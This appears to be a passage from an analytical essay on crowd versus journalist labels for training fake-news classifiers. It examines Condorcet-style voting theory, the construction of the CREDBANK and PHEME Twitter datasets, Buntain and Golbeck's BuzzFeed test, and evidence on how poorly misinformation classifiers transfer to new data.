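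Dietrich and Spiekermann recover independence by holding the common causes fixed. Among people who have all seen the same doctored photograph, one person's mistake is no longer evidence about another's. But these people may no longer be competent. In the earlier example, raters had a competence of 0.9 on two thirds of stories and 0.3 on the rest. Their votes on any one story were independent, although on a third of stories they were usually wrong. Across all stories they were right 70% of the time, but their votes had a correlation of 0.38. Condorcet's theorem requires both independence and competence under the same description of the task, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that real problems almost never meet this requirement.

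The two philosophers therefore replace the competence condition with a weaker one. Raters may be incompetent on some stories, as long as a competence of 70% is at least as common as one of 30%, a competence of 90% is at least as common as one of 10%, and so on. If votes are independent once the common causes are fixed, and raters are equally competent on any given story, larger groups are still more accurate. But their accuracy approaches a ceiling equal to the proportion of stories on which a rater is more likely to be right than wrong, plus half the proportion on which the chances are even.

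The 0.9 and 0.3 example has a ceiling of two thirds, but its large crowd did worse than an individual because it fails the weaker condition: a competence of 0.3 is common and one of 0.7 never occurs. If competence on the easy stories were 0.7 instead, the condition would hold, individuals would be right 57% of the time, and larger crowds would approach the same two thirds. In both cases, an expert who is right on 80% of the stories beats a crowd of any size.

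### Weighting votes by competence

When some raters are better than others, counting their votes equally can make the group less accurate. Shapley and Grofman consider two people who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. A majority vote of all five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the better two alone. But if the better two decide whenever they agree, and the other three decide by majority vote when those two disagree, the group is right 92.7% of the time.

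Nitzan and Paroush gave the general rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Suppose that a story is equally likely to be true or false before anyone votes, that votes are independent, and that each rater is equally accurate on true and false stories. A rater with competence p is then p/(1 − p) times as likely to vote "true" if the story is true as if it is false. This ratio is 4 for an expert with a competence of 80% and 1.5 for a layperson with one of 60%. Because the votes are independent, their ratios multiply. If four laypeople vote "true" and the expert votes "false", the odds that the story is true are 1.5⁴/4, or about 1.27 to 1, so the laypeople narrowly win. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives each vote a weight of

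w = log(p/(1 − p)).

The developer adds up the weights on each side and chooses the heavier side. With natural logarithms, the expert's weight is 1.39 and a layperson's is 0.41, so the expert's vote counts for about 3.4 lay votes. This is consistent with needing seventeen laypeople to match the expert, because seventeen people who are each right 60% of the time split on average 10.2 to 6.8, a margin of 3.4 votes. The expert alone and the majority vote of the seventeen laypeople are each right about 80% of the time, while the weighted vote of all eighteen is right about 86% of the time. A developer who already has some expert labels can therefore combine them with lay labels.

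In practice, p is hard to determine. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, study the case where a developer estimates each rater's competence from past questions with known answers. No rule is then best for every possible set of competences. Using the estimates directly can also go badly wrong, because a worker who gets all five test questions right has an estimated competence of 1 and so receives an infinite weight. For short records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse a safer weight, the estimated competence minus ½. This weight can't make use of a single outstanding rater as the optimal weights do, a problem that longer records solve.

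Weighting votes corrects for differences between raters, but not for stories that fool all of them. If every rater has a competence of 0.9 on most stories and 0.3 on the rest, they all get the same weight, and the weighted vote is the same as a majority vote. A single weight per person is also not enough for the credulous raters, whose rejections should get almost six times the weight of their acceptances.

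### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy devised a rule that can overturn a mistaken majority without using anyone's track record. Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because they know it is a large and historic city. A minority know that the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting votes by confidence doesn't help, because the two sides were about equally confident in the experiment.

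Under this rule, each person answers yes or no and also predicts what percentage of the others will answer yes. The developer averages the predictions, compares them with the actual votes, and picks the answer that got more votes than people predicted. Those who thought Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania expected almost everyone to agree, while those who knew better expected to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore predicted more yes votes than there were, so the developer would correctly pick "no", the surprisingly popular answer.

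The credulous raters also illustrate why this should work more generally. Suppose they know that people accept 95% of true stories and 70% of false ones, so a simple majority would accept both kinds. Someone unsure whether a story is true will predict an acceptance rate between those figures. If half of all stories are true and everyone reasons correctly from their own impression, the average prediction is about 81% for a false story and 84% for a true one. The rule labels the false story false because only 70% accept it, fewer than predicted, and labels the true story true because 95% accept it, more than predicted.

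Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The improvement varied a lot by task:

- On questions about US state capitals, which students at MIT and Princeton answered along with others from MIT, the rule cut errors by 48%.
- On 80 general-knowledge questions, it cut them by 14%. This was the only study with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. For 81% of the questions, their average prediction was between 40% and 60%, which left little room for the rule to overturn a majority.
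- On the art prices, the rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%, which removed the bias towards low prices.

The researchers also had 25 dermatologists judge whether skin lesions were malignant. In every study, the rule agreed with the truth better than the other methods did, after correcting for chance agreement. In the studies that measured confidence, it made 22.2% fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were more confident, but this difference was not statistically significant.

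Their proof that the rule finds the best-supported answer assumes a very large number of ideal reasoners. Their evidence is independent given the true answer, and they know how the votes would split if each answer were true. Real people may find the split too hard to predict, and if some guess 50%, the result moves towards an ordinary majority vote. Someone who wants a particular answer to win can also cheat by predicting few votes for it, which is a concern for political stories. Prelec and colleagues suggest a payment scheme that rewards honest answers.

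None of these experiments used news stories. The rule seems most promising for a hoax that a minority of raters recognise, if they also realise that most people will believe it. If nobody recognises the hoax, there is no informed minority to find, and Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that misleading evidence can make their method fail. The rule could also mislabel true stories. Suppose raters predict that 99% of people will accept an obviously true story, but 4% click the wrong button. Rejection is then more popular than predicted (4% against 1%), so the rule labels the story false, although a majority vote would have got it right.

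## How the crowd-labelled and journalist-labelled Twitter datasets were made

Buntain and Golbeck took their crowd labels from CREDBANK and their journalist labels from PHEME, two datasets made by other researchers. We need to know how these datasets were made to judge whether their raters were competent and made mostly different mistakes. Mitra and Gilbert built CREDBANK to record how credible people found the news on Twitter in general, while Zubiaga and colleagues built PHEME to follow rumours until somebody confirmed or debunked them.

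### From a billion tweets to 1,049 events

Mitra and Gilbert collected a 1% sample of public tweets, about 1.09 billion, over 96 days starting in October 2014. They discarded non-English tweets and apparent spam, such as any tweets from accounts less than a day old. They then used a topic model, a program that finds words that tend to occur together, to sort each batch of a million tweets into 50 topics, and searched Twitter for the top three words of each topic. For example, searching for "chelsea", "game" and "goal" found tweets about a goal in a football match.

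To filter out chatter, Mitra and Gilbert had ten Amazon Mechanical Turk workers look at the search results for each topic and decide whether the topic was about a real event of interest to others. They kept a topic if at least six of the ten thought so, which left 1,049 of the 46,850 topics, or about one in 45.

Thirty workers then rated the accuracy of each event within a few hours of its appearance on Twitter. A worker had to open the live search results, read the tweets, choose a rating from −2 to +2 and write a reason for it. Each task contained up to five events and took less than three minutes, so a worker spent about half a minute on each event in a full task. To qualify, workers had to score at least 75% on a test that also trained them. The test probably kept out people who were careless or had misunderstood the task, but workers who passed could still be unable to spot a false story.

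What the workers were rating is sometimes unclear, because tweets that share three search words may make different claims, or none. One event from January 2015 has the search words "school", "paris" and "attack". Some of its tweets mention reports of an attack at a school in Paris, while others report that a suspect in the Paris attack had been in school at the time. Seventeen of the thirty workers rated this mixture "certainly accurate". A few workers chose "certainly inaccurate" when they could find no common theme in the tweets, so that rating does not always mean that a worker thought a claim was false.

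### How well the workers agreed with librarians and with one another

Mitra and Gilbert chose 30 workers per event based on a five-day pilot, in which 40 workers and three reference librarians from their university rated the same 50 events. For each number of workers from 1 to 40, the researchers drew that many ratings per event at random, averaged them, and calculated the correlation with the librarians' average. They repeated this 10,000 times for each number. The correlation rose with the number of workers and levelled off at 30.

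We would expect a curve like this if averaging removes rater noise but leaves shared error. But it seems to have levelled off at only about 0.6, the highest value marked on the researchers' graph. Part of the remaining gap may be noise in the librarians' ratings, since there were only three librarians. If nearly all of the 50 events seemed accurate, there would also have been little variation in the ratings for the two groups to agree on. The rest would be error shared among the workers, error shared among the librarians, or a difference in how the two groups understood the question.

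The librarians rated the same tweets as the workers on a similar web page, and nobody compared either group's ratings with what turned out to be true. The pilot therefore shows how closely the workers matched the librarians' impressions, not how often either group was right. Mitra, Wright and Gilbert (2017), in *Credibility and the Dynamics of Collective Attention*, describe the ratings as "expert-level human judgment", which seems generous for a correlation of about 0.6. They also acknowledge that the process "cannot arrive at the truth" and treat the ratings as a measure of perceived credibility.

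The workers' averaged ratings were fairly reliable. Mitra and Gilbert report an intraclass correlation of 0.77, which means that about 77% of the variance in the events' average ratings came from differences between events, and the rest from differences between raters. Individual ratings were much less reliable. If R is the reliability of an average of n ratings, the reliability of a single rating is

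r = R/(n − (n − 1)R) = 0.77/(30 − 29 × 0.77) ≈ 0.10.

One worker's rating therefore gave a developer very little information, and most of the reliability came from averaging. By the same formula, raising the reliability of the average to 0.9 would take about 80 workers per event.

The intraclass correlation also counts shared error as reliability, so a high value does not show that the workers were right.

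### Why almost every event is "certainly accurate"

For 1,000 of the 1,049 events (95.3%), more than half of the workers chose "certainly accurate". No rating had a majority for the other 49, so a majority vote would have labelled 1,000 events accurate and none inaccurate. One of those 49 was a false rumour that a kicker for Baylor University's American football team had died after a hard hit. "Certainly inaccurate" was the most common rating for that event, but fewer than half of the workers chose it.

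One explanation is that most of what trends on Twitter is true. Many of the events were goals, product launches and celebrity deaths, which are hard to get wrong. The workers may also have been credulous. Nobody established which of the 1,049 events were real, so it is impossible to tell how much each factor contributed.

Mitra and Gilbert nevertheless write that 23.46% of the events "were not perceived to be credible", and they call this figure alarming. It is the share of events for which fewer than 70% of workers chose "certainly accurate". Suppose twenty workers rate an event "certainly accurate" and the other ten rate it "probably accurate". Nobody doubts the event and its mean rating is 1.67 out of 2, but it counts as not credible because only 67% of workers chose the top rating. The figure also depends heavily on the cut-off:

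| Share of workers who must choose "certainly accurate" | Events that fall short |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 60% | 10.2% |
| 70% | 23.5% |
| 80% | 44.7% |
| 90% | 79.7% |
| 100% | 97.6% |

The 23% figure therefore measures how often workers failed to agree on the top rating. Some of the events that did not reach that agreement were real. One was the Ebola diagnosis that New York officials announced in October 2014. Twenty of thirty workers rated it "certainly accurate", three "probably accurate" and five "uncertain", while two thought it inaccurate.

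A developer who needs examples of inaccurate events can't get them from CREDBANK by majority vote and has to use the mean ratings, which are also mostly positive. For example, tweets about who would be the next football coach at the University of Michigan were mainly speculation, and only seven of thirty workers rated them "certainly accurate", but the tweets' mean rating was still 0.93. A "low" rating in CREDBANK is low relative to other events but usually still on the accurate side of the scale.

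CREDBANK also contains some events more than once, because a story that stayed popular long enough could be collected again. Mitra and colleagues used a larger version of the corpus with 1,377 events and had 1,138 left after removing repeats. A developer who puts one copy of an event in the training data and another in the test data would overestimate how well a classifier handles new events.

### Were workers paid to agree?

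At the event-detection stage, workers earned $0.15 for judging ten topics and another $0.15 if their answers matched the crowd's most common ones. It is unclear whether the people who rated credibility could earn a similar bonus. Mitra and Gilbert write that they designed the second task on the "same principles" as the first, then mention the screening test but no bonus.

Mitra's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Social Media Credibility* (2017), repeats this description. It also reports the experiments behind the pay scheme, from which Mitra concluded that the best strategy was to screen and train workers and then offer them financial incentives. In one condition, workers could double their pay by closely matching the most common answers of 39 others. This bonus probably applied to the credibility ratings too, since it would be odd to reach that conclusion and then leave the incentive out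 of the main task. Neither account mentions a bonus for the ratings, but neither gives the basic pay either, so the omission is only weak evidence that there was no bonus.

If pay depended on agreement with other workers, it would have given workers a reason to report what they expected others to answer instead of what they believed. Suppose 40% of workers doubt one event and 20% doubt another. A doubter who expects to be outnumbered earns more by answering "certainly accurate". If half of the doubters do this, the share of workers reporting doubt falls to 20% for the first event and 10% for the second. The first event still looks less credible, but the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10, so noise in the ratings could more easily reverse the order.

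The harm would be greatest for convincing hoaxes, because anyone who recognised one would expect most others to believe it. In the example about Pennsylvania's capital, people who knew it was Harrisburg would have been paid to agree that it was Philadelphia.

Such a bonus also violates independence, even though workers never see one another's ratings. Each worker is trying to guess what the others will say, so when the popular answer is wrong, they tend to be wrong together. The bonus may also have worsened the skew, since "certainly accurate" was the obvious guess.

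Mitra had some experimental evidence that incentives improve quality, but one of the two measures of quality was agreement with the crowd's most common answer. A bonus for conformity can raise that agreement without making anyone more accurate. The other measure, agreement with experts, avoids this problem. A bonus is also less worrying at the event-detection stage, because workers had a definition of an event and mostly needed to apply it carefully.

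### How journalists labelled the rumours in PHEME

Zubiaga and colleagues started from nine news events. Five were breaking stories:

- the unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, after a police officer shot Michael Brown
- the shootings at Canada's parliament in Ottawa
- the siege of a café in Sydney
- the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in Paris
- the Germanwings plane crash in the French Alps

The other four were specific rumours that the researchers already knew about. They concerned the Prince concert, the Bern museum's art collection, Vladimir Putin's ten-day absence from public view, and a claim that the footballer Michael Essien had caught Ebola.

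The researchers kept only widely shared tweets, with thresholds of up to 100 retweets for the largest events. The swissinfo.ch journalists went through 7,507 of these and marked 2,695 as rumours, which they grouped into 250 stories. Once the facts had settled, they marked each story as true, false or unverified, and where possible picked out the tweet that resolved it.

Labelling every reply in 2,695 threads would have cost too much, so Zubiaga and colleagues drew a random sample of 330 threads (159 true, 68 false and 103 unverified). They hired crowd workers to label whether each tweet in the sample supported the rumour, how certain its author seemed and what evidence it gave, but not to judge whether the rumours were true.

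Since the journalists gave one verdict per story, the 330 threads have only 140 separate verdicts, and a single mistake could mislabel several threads. Of the 227 threads labelled true or false, 98 have no tweet that settles the question. For those 98, the journalists may have relied on news reports or on tweets outside the collection, which a classifier would not have.

*Towards Detecting Rumours in Social Media* (Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues, 2015) describes how a team of journalists labelled 1,185 threads about Ferguson in nearly eight hours. The journalists discussed the threads as they went, rather than working independently, to make the labels as good as possible. They could also search the web. They spent an average of 23.5 seconds per thread deciding whether it was a rumour and which story it belonged to, but not whether the story was true.

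### The non-expert check

Kochkina and colleagues reported in 2018 that a non-expert matched the journalists' labels on 60–65% of the rumour stories from PHEME's five breaking events. This is the best evidence on whether laypeople could have supplied the labels, but the score is less impressive when compared with simple guessing. In the larger version of PHEME that Kochkina and colleagues released, 51% of the rumour threads from these events are true, so someone who always answered "true" would match the journalists about half the time. Someone who knew only the most common label for each event ("unverified" for Ferguson, "false" for Germanwings and "true" for the other three) would match them on 65% of threads. The comparison is rough, because the non-expert's score is for stories and these figures are for threads.

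The non-expert, who co-wrote the paper, probably knew more about rumours than a typical crowd worker. We also can't infer how well a crowd would do from one person's score, because a crowd's performance depends on how often its members make the same mistakes.

### When the label follows the event

PHEME's labels are unevenly spread across its events. In the larger version, 266 of the 284 rumour threads about Ferguson are unverified, 222 of the 229 about Prince are false, and 59 of the 61 about the Bern museum are true. A classifier could do well on these threads by learning that tweets mentioning Prince are false, but that would not help it classify tweets about any other story.

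In *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection*, Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany (2021) trained nine language models to label rumours from the five breaking events as true, false or unverified. They measured performance by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a classifier finds the threads in each class without mislabelling others. The best model scored 87.7 when threads from every event appeared in both the training and test data, but only 29.0 when it was trained on four events and tested on the *Charlie Hebdo* attack. All nine models scored between 24 and 37 on that second test, where random guessing among three labels would score about 33.

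A tweet's date also partly predicts its label. A classifier given only the first three digits of each tweet's identification number, which roughly indicate when it was posted, scored 43.5 on all nine events with four labels (the fourth was "not a rumour"), compared with 26.8 for random guessing. Pelrine and colleagues found much worse cases in other datasets, but this is another reason to be suspicious of classifiers that do well on PHEME and haven't been tested on new events.

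### Which conditions the datasets meet

The datasets differ in much more than who supplied the labels:

| | CREDBANK | PHEME |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Topics from a 1% sample of Twitter that most workers considered events | Widely shared tweets about nine chosen events that journalists considered rumours |
| Question | How accurate do these tweets seem? | Did this story prove to be true? |
| Evidence | Live tweets, plus anything a worker looked up | Tweets, replies, web searches and knowledge of how events turned out |
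| Timing | Within hours | After the facts had settled |
| Raters per item | 30 workers | One verdict from a team of journalists |
| Scale | Five points, from −2 to +2 | True, false or unverified |

If a classifier trained on one dataset does better than a classifier trained on the other, any of these differences could be the reason.

CREDBANK comes closer to meeting the independence condition. Thirty people rated each event separately, enough to remove most rater noise. But they read many of the same tweets and trusted some of the same sources. For example, one worker rated the expected release of schoolgirls kidnapped in Nigeria "probably accurate" because the BBC was "cautiously optimistic". If the BBC was misled, every worker who relied on it was misled too. A bonus for matching the majority would have weakened independence further.

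We know less about the workers' competence. They were probably right about most events, because most events were probably real, but a crowd that believed everything would have produced similar labels. Condorcet's theorem also requires raters to be right more often than wrong on false stories, and the few clear examples are not encouraging. The mean ratings may still rank events well, since a constant bias would not change their order. Apart from shared error, the main threat to this ranking is crowding at the top of the scale. When most workers rate nearly every event +2, the ranking depends on small differences in the means.

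PHEME's strengths are the opposite of CREDBANK's. With hindsight, the journalists should have been very competent at judging stories that had been settled, and they could label the rest "unverified" instead of guessing. But they did not judge independently, and they recorded only one verdict per story, so there are no individual judgements to average. Discussion may still have improved the labels, since a journalist who found an official denial could show it to the others, but it also prevents us from measuring how often they would have disagreed. PHEME therefore has no equivalent of CREDBANK's 0.77.

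## The test in which crowd labels beat journalist labels

Buntain and Golbeck wanted to detect fake news in popular Twitter threads. CREDBANK and PHEME were not made for that purpose, and *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (2018) describes both as not ideal for it. Buntain and Golbeck therefore used the two datasets only to train classifiers and to test each one on data from the dataset it was trained on, and took their main test set from a third source, stories that journalists at BuzzFeed News had fact-checked.

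### The BuzzFeed test set

In September 2016, shortly before the US presidential election, reporters at BuzzFeed News checked every post that nine Facebook pages published over seven weekdays. Three pages were right-wing, three left-wing and three mainstream. The reporters rated each of the 2,282 posts "mostly true", "mixture of true and false", "mostly false" or "no factual content". One false story, from a fake news site, claimed that rioters in Charlotte would lose their food stamps.

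Buntain and Golbeck searched Twitter for the headlines of the most widely shared stories from the partisan pages. For each headline, they kept up to three of the most retweeted tweets and their replies. This gave them 35 threads, 15 about mostly true stories and 20 about mostly false ones.

The reference labels are therefore expert labels, but each usually comes from one journalist. The same survey gives the number of journalists per post as five, which conflicts with BuzzFeed's account. A second person rated a post only if the first was unsure, and a third settled any disagreement and reviewed every "mostly false" rating. BuzzFeed News (2016) corrected four of its "mostly false" ratings after the owner of one right-wing page complained, and one of those posts turned out to be mostly true. One wrong label among the 20 false threads in the test set would affect 15 of the 300 pairs of true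 and false threads used to compute each AUC.

The test is easier than real moderation in one respect, because it leaves out posts rated a mixture of true and false. BuzzFeed found 245 of these, compared with 104 mostly false posts. Political leaning could also confound the results. Right-wing pages published 82 of the 104 mostly false posts, so if the 35 threads are similarly skewed, a classifier could do well by distinguishing right-wing from left-wing conversations.

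### Turning thirty ratings into one label

A majority vote would have labelled almost every CREDBANK event accurate, so Buntain and Golbeck used mean ratings instead. They labelled the top 15% of events accurate and the bottom 15% inaccurate, and discarded the rest. An event counted as inaccurate if its mean rating was below 1.467 on the scale from −2 to +2.

This cut-off is so high that workers had rated most of the "inaccurate" events as probably or certainly accurate. If thirteen workers rate an event +2 and seventeen rate it +1, its mean is about 1.43, which is below the cut-off even though nobody doubts the event. The real Ebola diagnosis in New York also falls below the cut-off, with a mean of at most 1.37. The classifier was therefore learning to distinguish events that nearly everyone fully believed from events that people believed a little less.

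The conversion has two advantages. It depends only on how events rank, so a bias that shifts every rating equally doesn't affect the labels. It also keeps only the extremes, which removes the events that rater noise could most easily have put in the wrong class. If the mean ratings roughly followed a bell curve with a reliability of 0.77, fewer than 3% of the "inaccurate" events would have true ratings above average. But if a hoax fooled all thirty workers, it went into the training data labeled as accurate.

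PHEME needed less conversion because the journalists had already given verdicts of true and false. It has more true threads than false ones, whereas taking 15% from each end of CREDBANK gives classes of about the same size.

CREDBANK's workers rated events rather than threads, so Buntain and Golbeck also had to use popular threads to represent the events. A thread could therefore get a rating that workers had given to something else. One event, for example, mixed two stories about Paris, so a thread about a suspect's school days would have the same rating as one about an attack at a school.

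### From 45 features to a classifier

For each dataset, Buntain and Golbeck looked for the subset of their 45 features that gave a random forest the best AUC in cross-validation. Cross-validation divides the data into parts and, for each part, trains a model on the others and tests it on that part.

On the dataset that supplied the training labels, the journalist-trained classifier had an AUC of 0.74 and the crowd-trained one 0.72. Both figures are probably too high, because they come from the same cross-validation that chose the features. When a researcher tries many sets of features and reports the best score, that score is partly due to chance.

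PHEME's figure is especially doubtful because ordinary cross-validation can put threads about the same story in both the training and test sets. A classifier in *Interpretable Rumor Detection in Microblogs by Attending to User Interactions* (2020) scored 37.5 points lower, out of 100, on PHEME events that were missing from its training data than it did with a random split. The language models that Pelrine and colleagues tested also did much worse on such events.

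Language may have provided another shortcut. Of the 330 threads in PHEME (2016), 33 are in German, so features that count English words would find very little in them. If most of those threads had the same verdict, a classifier could have learned to associate a lack of English words with that verdict, an association that would be useless on American political stories.

In a companion paper, *I Want to Believe* (2017), Buntain and Golbeck report that the features useful for the crowd-labeled dataset had little overlap with those useful for the journalist-labeled one, and that each classifier was poor at predicting the other group's labels. The classifiers' outputs were still correlated. The researchers concluded that crowd workers and journalists were assessing different but related aspects of a story.

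### The results

| Training labels | AUC at home | AUC on BuzzFeed threads | BuzzFeed threads classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd (CREDBANK) | 0.72 | 0.738 | 65.3% |
| Journalists (PHEME) | 0.74 | 0.365 | 34.1% |
| Both pooled | not applicable | 0.531 | 51.0% |

Only the crowd-trained classifier did clearly better than an AUC of 0.5. Adding the journalists' labels to its training data made it much worse. The crowd-trained classifier came closer to BuzzFeed's verdicts than the journalist-trained one did, even though journalists also supplied those reference labels, which might have given the journalist-trained classifier an advantage.

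The accuracy figures are less impressive than the AUC. Someone who called all 35 threads false would be right about 57% of them, and the crowd-trained classifier got only about three more right. Reversing all the journalist-trained classifier's answers would have made it right 65.9% of the time, slightly more often than the crowd-trained one, but nobody could have known to reverse them without already having BuzzFeed's labels.

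The mix of true and false threads doesn't fully explain the journalist-trained classifier's failure. More than two thirds of PHEME's settled threads are true, so a classifier trained on them might call too many stories true. But calling every story true would have been right 43% of the time, and the classifier was right only 34.1% of the time. Its AUC, which depends only on how the threads are ranked, was also below chance.

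### How much can 35 threads show?

Buntain and Golbeck tested whether each classifier's predictions were associated with BuzzFeed's labels and found no statistically significant association. For the crowd-trained classifier, p was 0.094, meaning that if its predictions and the labels were unrelated, an association at least this strong would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The published statistic is consistent with 24 correct predictions out of 35 and a standard correction for small samples. Without the correction, the same counts would give a p of about 0.04, so whether the result meets the usual 0.05 threshold depends on whether the correction is used.

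The AUC gives somewhat stronger evidence, because it uses the whole ranking instead of a yes-or-no answer for each thread. For a classifier that guesses at random, the standard error of the AUC with n true and m false threads is

√((n + m + 1)/(12nm)) = √(36/3,600) = 0.1.

The crowd-trained classifier's score of 0.738 is 2.4 standard errors above chance, which would happen by luck about 2% of the time. The journalist-trained classifier's score of 0.365 is about 1.4 standard errors below chance. That isn't unusual for a classifier that has learned nothing useful, so there is little evidence that the journalists' labels were misleading.

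The gap between the two is a separate question. Away from 0.5 the standard errors are slightly smaller, at about 0.09 for each classifier. If the two estimates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.088² + 0.094²) ≈ 0.13,

and the observed gap of 0.373 would be 2.9 times that. The estimates are not really independent, because both classifiers ranked the same threads. In the worst case, luck that helped one would always hurt the other, and the standard error would be 0.18. The gap would still be about twice as large. The evidence that one classifier did better than the other is therefore stronger than the evidence that either differs from chance.

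However, this calculation treats the 35 threads as independent, and several of them share a headline. With at most three threads per headline, there could be as few as 12 headlines. If threads with the same headline were effectively copies, the standard error of the gap would rise from 0.13 to about 0.22, and the gap would be only 1.7 standard errors. These threads have different authors and replies but certainly the same label, so the gap is probably between 1.7 and 2.9 standard errors.

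Testing more BuzzFeed threads would reduce this uncertainty, but it would not show whether the difference came from who labelled the training data. The test used only one crowd-labelled training dataset, CREDBANK, and one journalist-labelled one, PHEME, and the two differ in many other ways. Even a very precise comparison would show only that CREDBANK was better training data than PHEME for this task. *The Web of False Information* (2018), a survey of research on the subject, repeats the finding that crowd-trained models do better but mentions neither problem.

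### Did averaging thirty raters help?

The wisdom of crowds is an obvious explanation for the result. Single CREDBANK ratings were so unreliable that they probably had to be averaged to be useful.

It's much less clear that averaging explains why the crowd's labels were better than the journalists'. The journalists labelled rumours with hindsight and could discuss them, so their labels had less noise for averaging to remove. Random errors in their labels would have pulled the classifier's AUC towards 0.5, not below it. If the AUC of 0.365 isn't due to chance, the patterns the classifier learned from PHEME must have been reversed in BuzzFeed's stories, which needs a different explanation.

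Noise also doesn't explain the pooled classifier's result well. Adding PHEME's threads to CREDBANK's lowered the AUC from 0.738 to 0.531. If crowd and journalist labels were noisy measurements of the same thing, the added threads would normally help or do little harm. Some of the fall could be luck because there were so few test threads, but we would expect a fall like this if the two datasets taught the classifier conflicting patterns.

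### Believability and hindsight

Buntain and Golbeck's explanation is that the crowd judged plausibility and the journalists judged truth. This could favour the crowd labels because plausibility is easier to detect in a thread. Whatever made CREDBANK's workers hesitate, such as vague wording or sceptical replies, could also show up in the classifier's features. The journalists waited to see what happened before they judged a story. People tweeting about the Prince concert were excited because they expected him to appear, and their early tweets would have looked the same if he had. A classifier trained on the journalists' labels has to predict the outcome from tweets by people who didn't know it yet.

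On this account, the journalists may have been better at finding the truth, but the crowd's labels helped because they were easier to learn and because false political stories tend to provoke doubt.

*Latent Fact-Checking* (2026) supports part of this idea in a very different kind of system. It searches language models for a "falsehood direction", a pattern of internal activity that separates false claims from true ones. Directions learned from AVeriTeC, a dataset whose labels depend more on outside evidence, lost up to 20% of their accuracy on another dataset. Directions learned from two datasets of bare statements typically lost 5–10% when transferred between them. The study suggests that dependence on evidence is one likely reason, though the datasets also differed in how evenly they were divided between true and false claims.

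Two findings count against the explanation that hindsight verdicts left little trace in a thread. First, if it were right, a classifier trained and tested on PHEME should have done worse than one trained and tested on CREDBANK, but the AUCs were 0.74 for PHEME and 0.72 for CREDBANK. This is not decisive, because PHEME's figure may be inflated for the reasons above. Second, *Danish Stance Classification and Rumour Resolution* (2019) trained a classifier on PHEME and tested it on rumours from Danish Reddit. The classifier transferred quite well when its only input was stance labels, which record how each reply responds to the rumour. The journalists' verdicts must therefore have been related to how people replied, in a pattern that held in another language and on another platform. Buntain and Golbeck's features may have captured this pattern poorly, or mixed it with others that transferred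 badly.

### Different events, different examples

PHEME mostly covers shootings, a siege and a plane crash, while BuzzFeed's stories are about partisan politics. Similar conversations can mean different things in these settings. Suppose that, during a siege, people mainly contradict a rumour when they have seen an official denial. A classifier would correctly learn that disagreement suggests falsehood. But political opponents also dispute true stories, perhaps more fiercely if the story is damaging. If true stories attracted more disagreement than false ones in the BuzzFeed threads, the same classifier would rank them in the wrong order.

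This example is hypothetical, but the mechanism could produce an AUC below 0.5 even if the journalists had labelled every rumour correctly. CREDBANK covers more kinds of events, including sport, politics and celebrity news, so a classifier trained on it may be less likely to learn a pattern that holds only in emergencies. If so, the advantage came from how Mitra and Gilbert sampled tweets, and journalists labelling the same events might have produced equally good training data.

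CREDBANK's classifier may also have done better because it learned from only the clearest 30% of events, while PHEME's learned from rumours regardless of how clear-cut they were. Developers could not have filtered PHEME's threads this way because the journalists did not record how sure they were. With many raters, developers can use disagreement to decide which examples to leave out, but several journalists working separately could provide the same benefit.

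Matching events to threads could have either hurt or helped the crowd-trained classifier. Giving a thread the rating of a whole event adds errors to CREDBANK's labels, which should have made the classifier worse. But choosing popular threads may have made CREDBANK's examples more like BuzzFeed's, which were also among the most retweeted. Buntain and Golbeck acknowledge that their method applies only to popular threads. It relies on measuring a conversation, so it has little data when a false story has just appeared or has attracted few replies.

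### How well such classifiers usually transfer

Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a larger set of test threads. There is much more evidence on how misinformation classifiers perform on new datasets, and they usually do far worse. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (2026) reports 3,375 experiments on posts with text and images, and transfer between datasets was still difficult.

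The most relevant evidence comes from Kochkina, Hossain and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the generalisability of neural rumour verification models*. They trained five kinds of classifier to label threads as true, false, unverified or not a rumour, using either PHEME or Twitter15, a dataset whose labels come from rumour-debunking websites. They then tested the classifiers on both datasets. On average, those trained on Twitter15 correctly labelled 74% of Twitter15 threads but only 18% of PHEME threads, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Those trained on PHEME correctly labelled 56% of PHEME threads and 35% of Twitter15 threads.

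Professionals labelled both datasets, so a classifier can fall below chance on new data even when no crowd labels are involved. Some of the fall in accuracy comes from the datasets' different proportions of each label, which would not affect an AUC. PHEME was also the better training set of the two, which makes it harder to believe that its labels are generally bad for training. Kochkina and colleagues attribute its advantage to the variety of its events. The classifiers transferred even less well to newer rumours. On threads about COVID-19, none had a better macro F1 than a rule that always answered "true".

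Ni, Li and Kao (2021), in *True or False*, ran a similar test with BERT, a language model, trained separately on five datasets. Its F1 scores were between 82 and 91 out of 100 on the dataset it had trained on, and between 24 and 61 on the others. Kochkina and colleagues object that the PHEME labels in this study recorded whether a thread was a rumour, while those in other datasets recorded whether a claim was true. The results involving PHEME therefore reflect a change of question as well as a change of dataset. Buntain and Golbeck's comparison has a milder form of this problem if the crowd judged plausibility. But Ni and colleagues also found large drops where the objection doesn't apply. A classifier trained on headlines checked by PolitiFact scored 86 on other PolitiFact headlines and 37 on celebrity news from GossipCop.

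Ni and colleagues also looked at which words their classifiers relied on. In Twitter15 and a related dataset, the word "Obama" appeared almost entirely in false examples, so the classifiers learned to treat it as a sign of falsehood. When the researchers reversed the meaning of examples containing "Obama" and two other such words, and changed their labels to match, accuracy fell by 17 and 23 percentage points. Buntain and Golbeck's features don't include names like these, which should protect their classifiers from this shortcut. But avoiding individual words isn't enough, since some of the classifiers Kochkina and colleagues tested used the structure of the conversation and still transferred badly.

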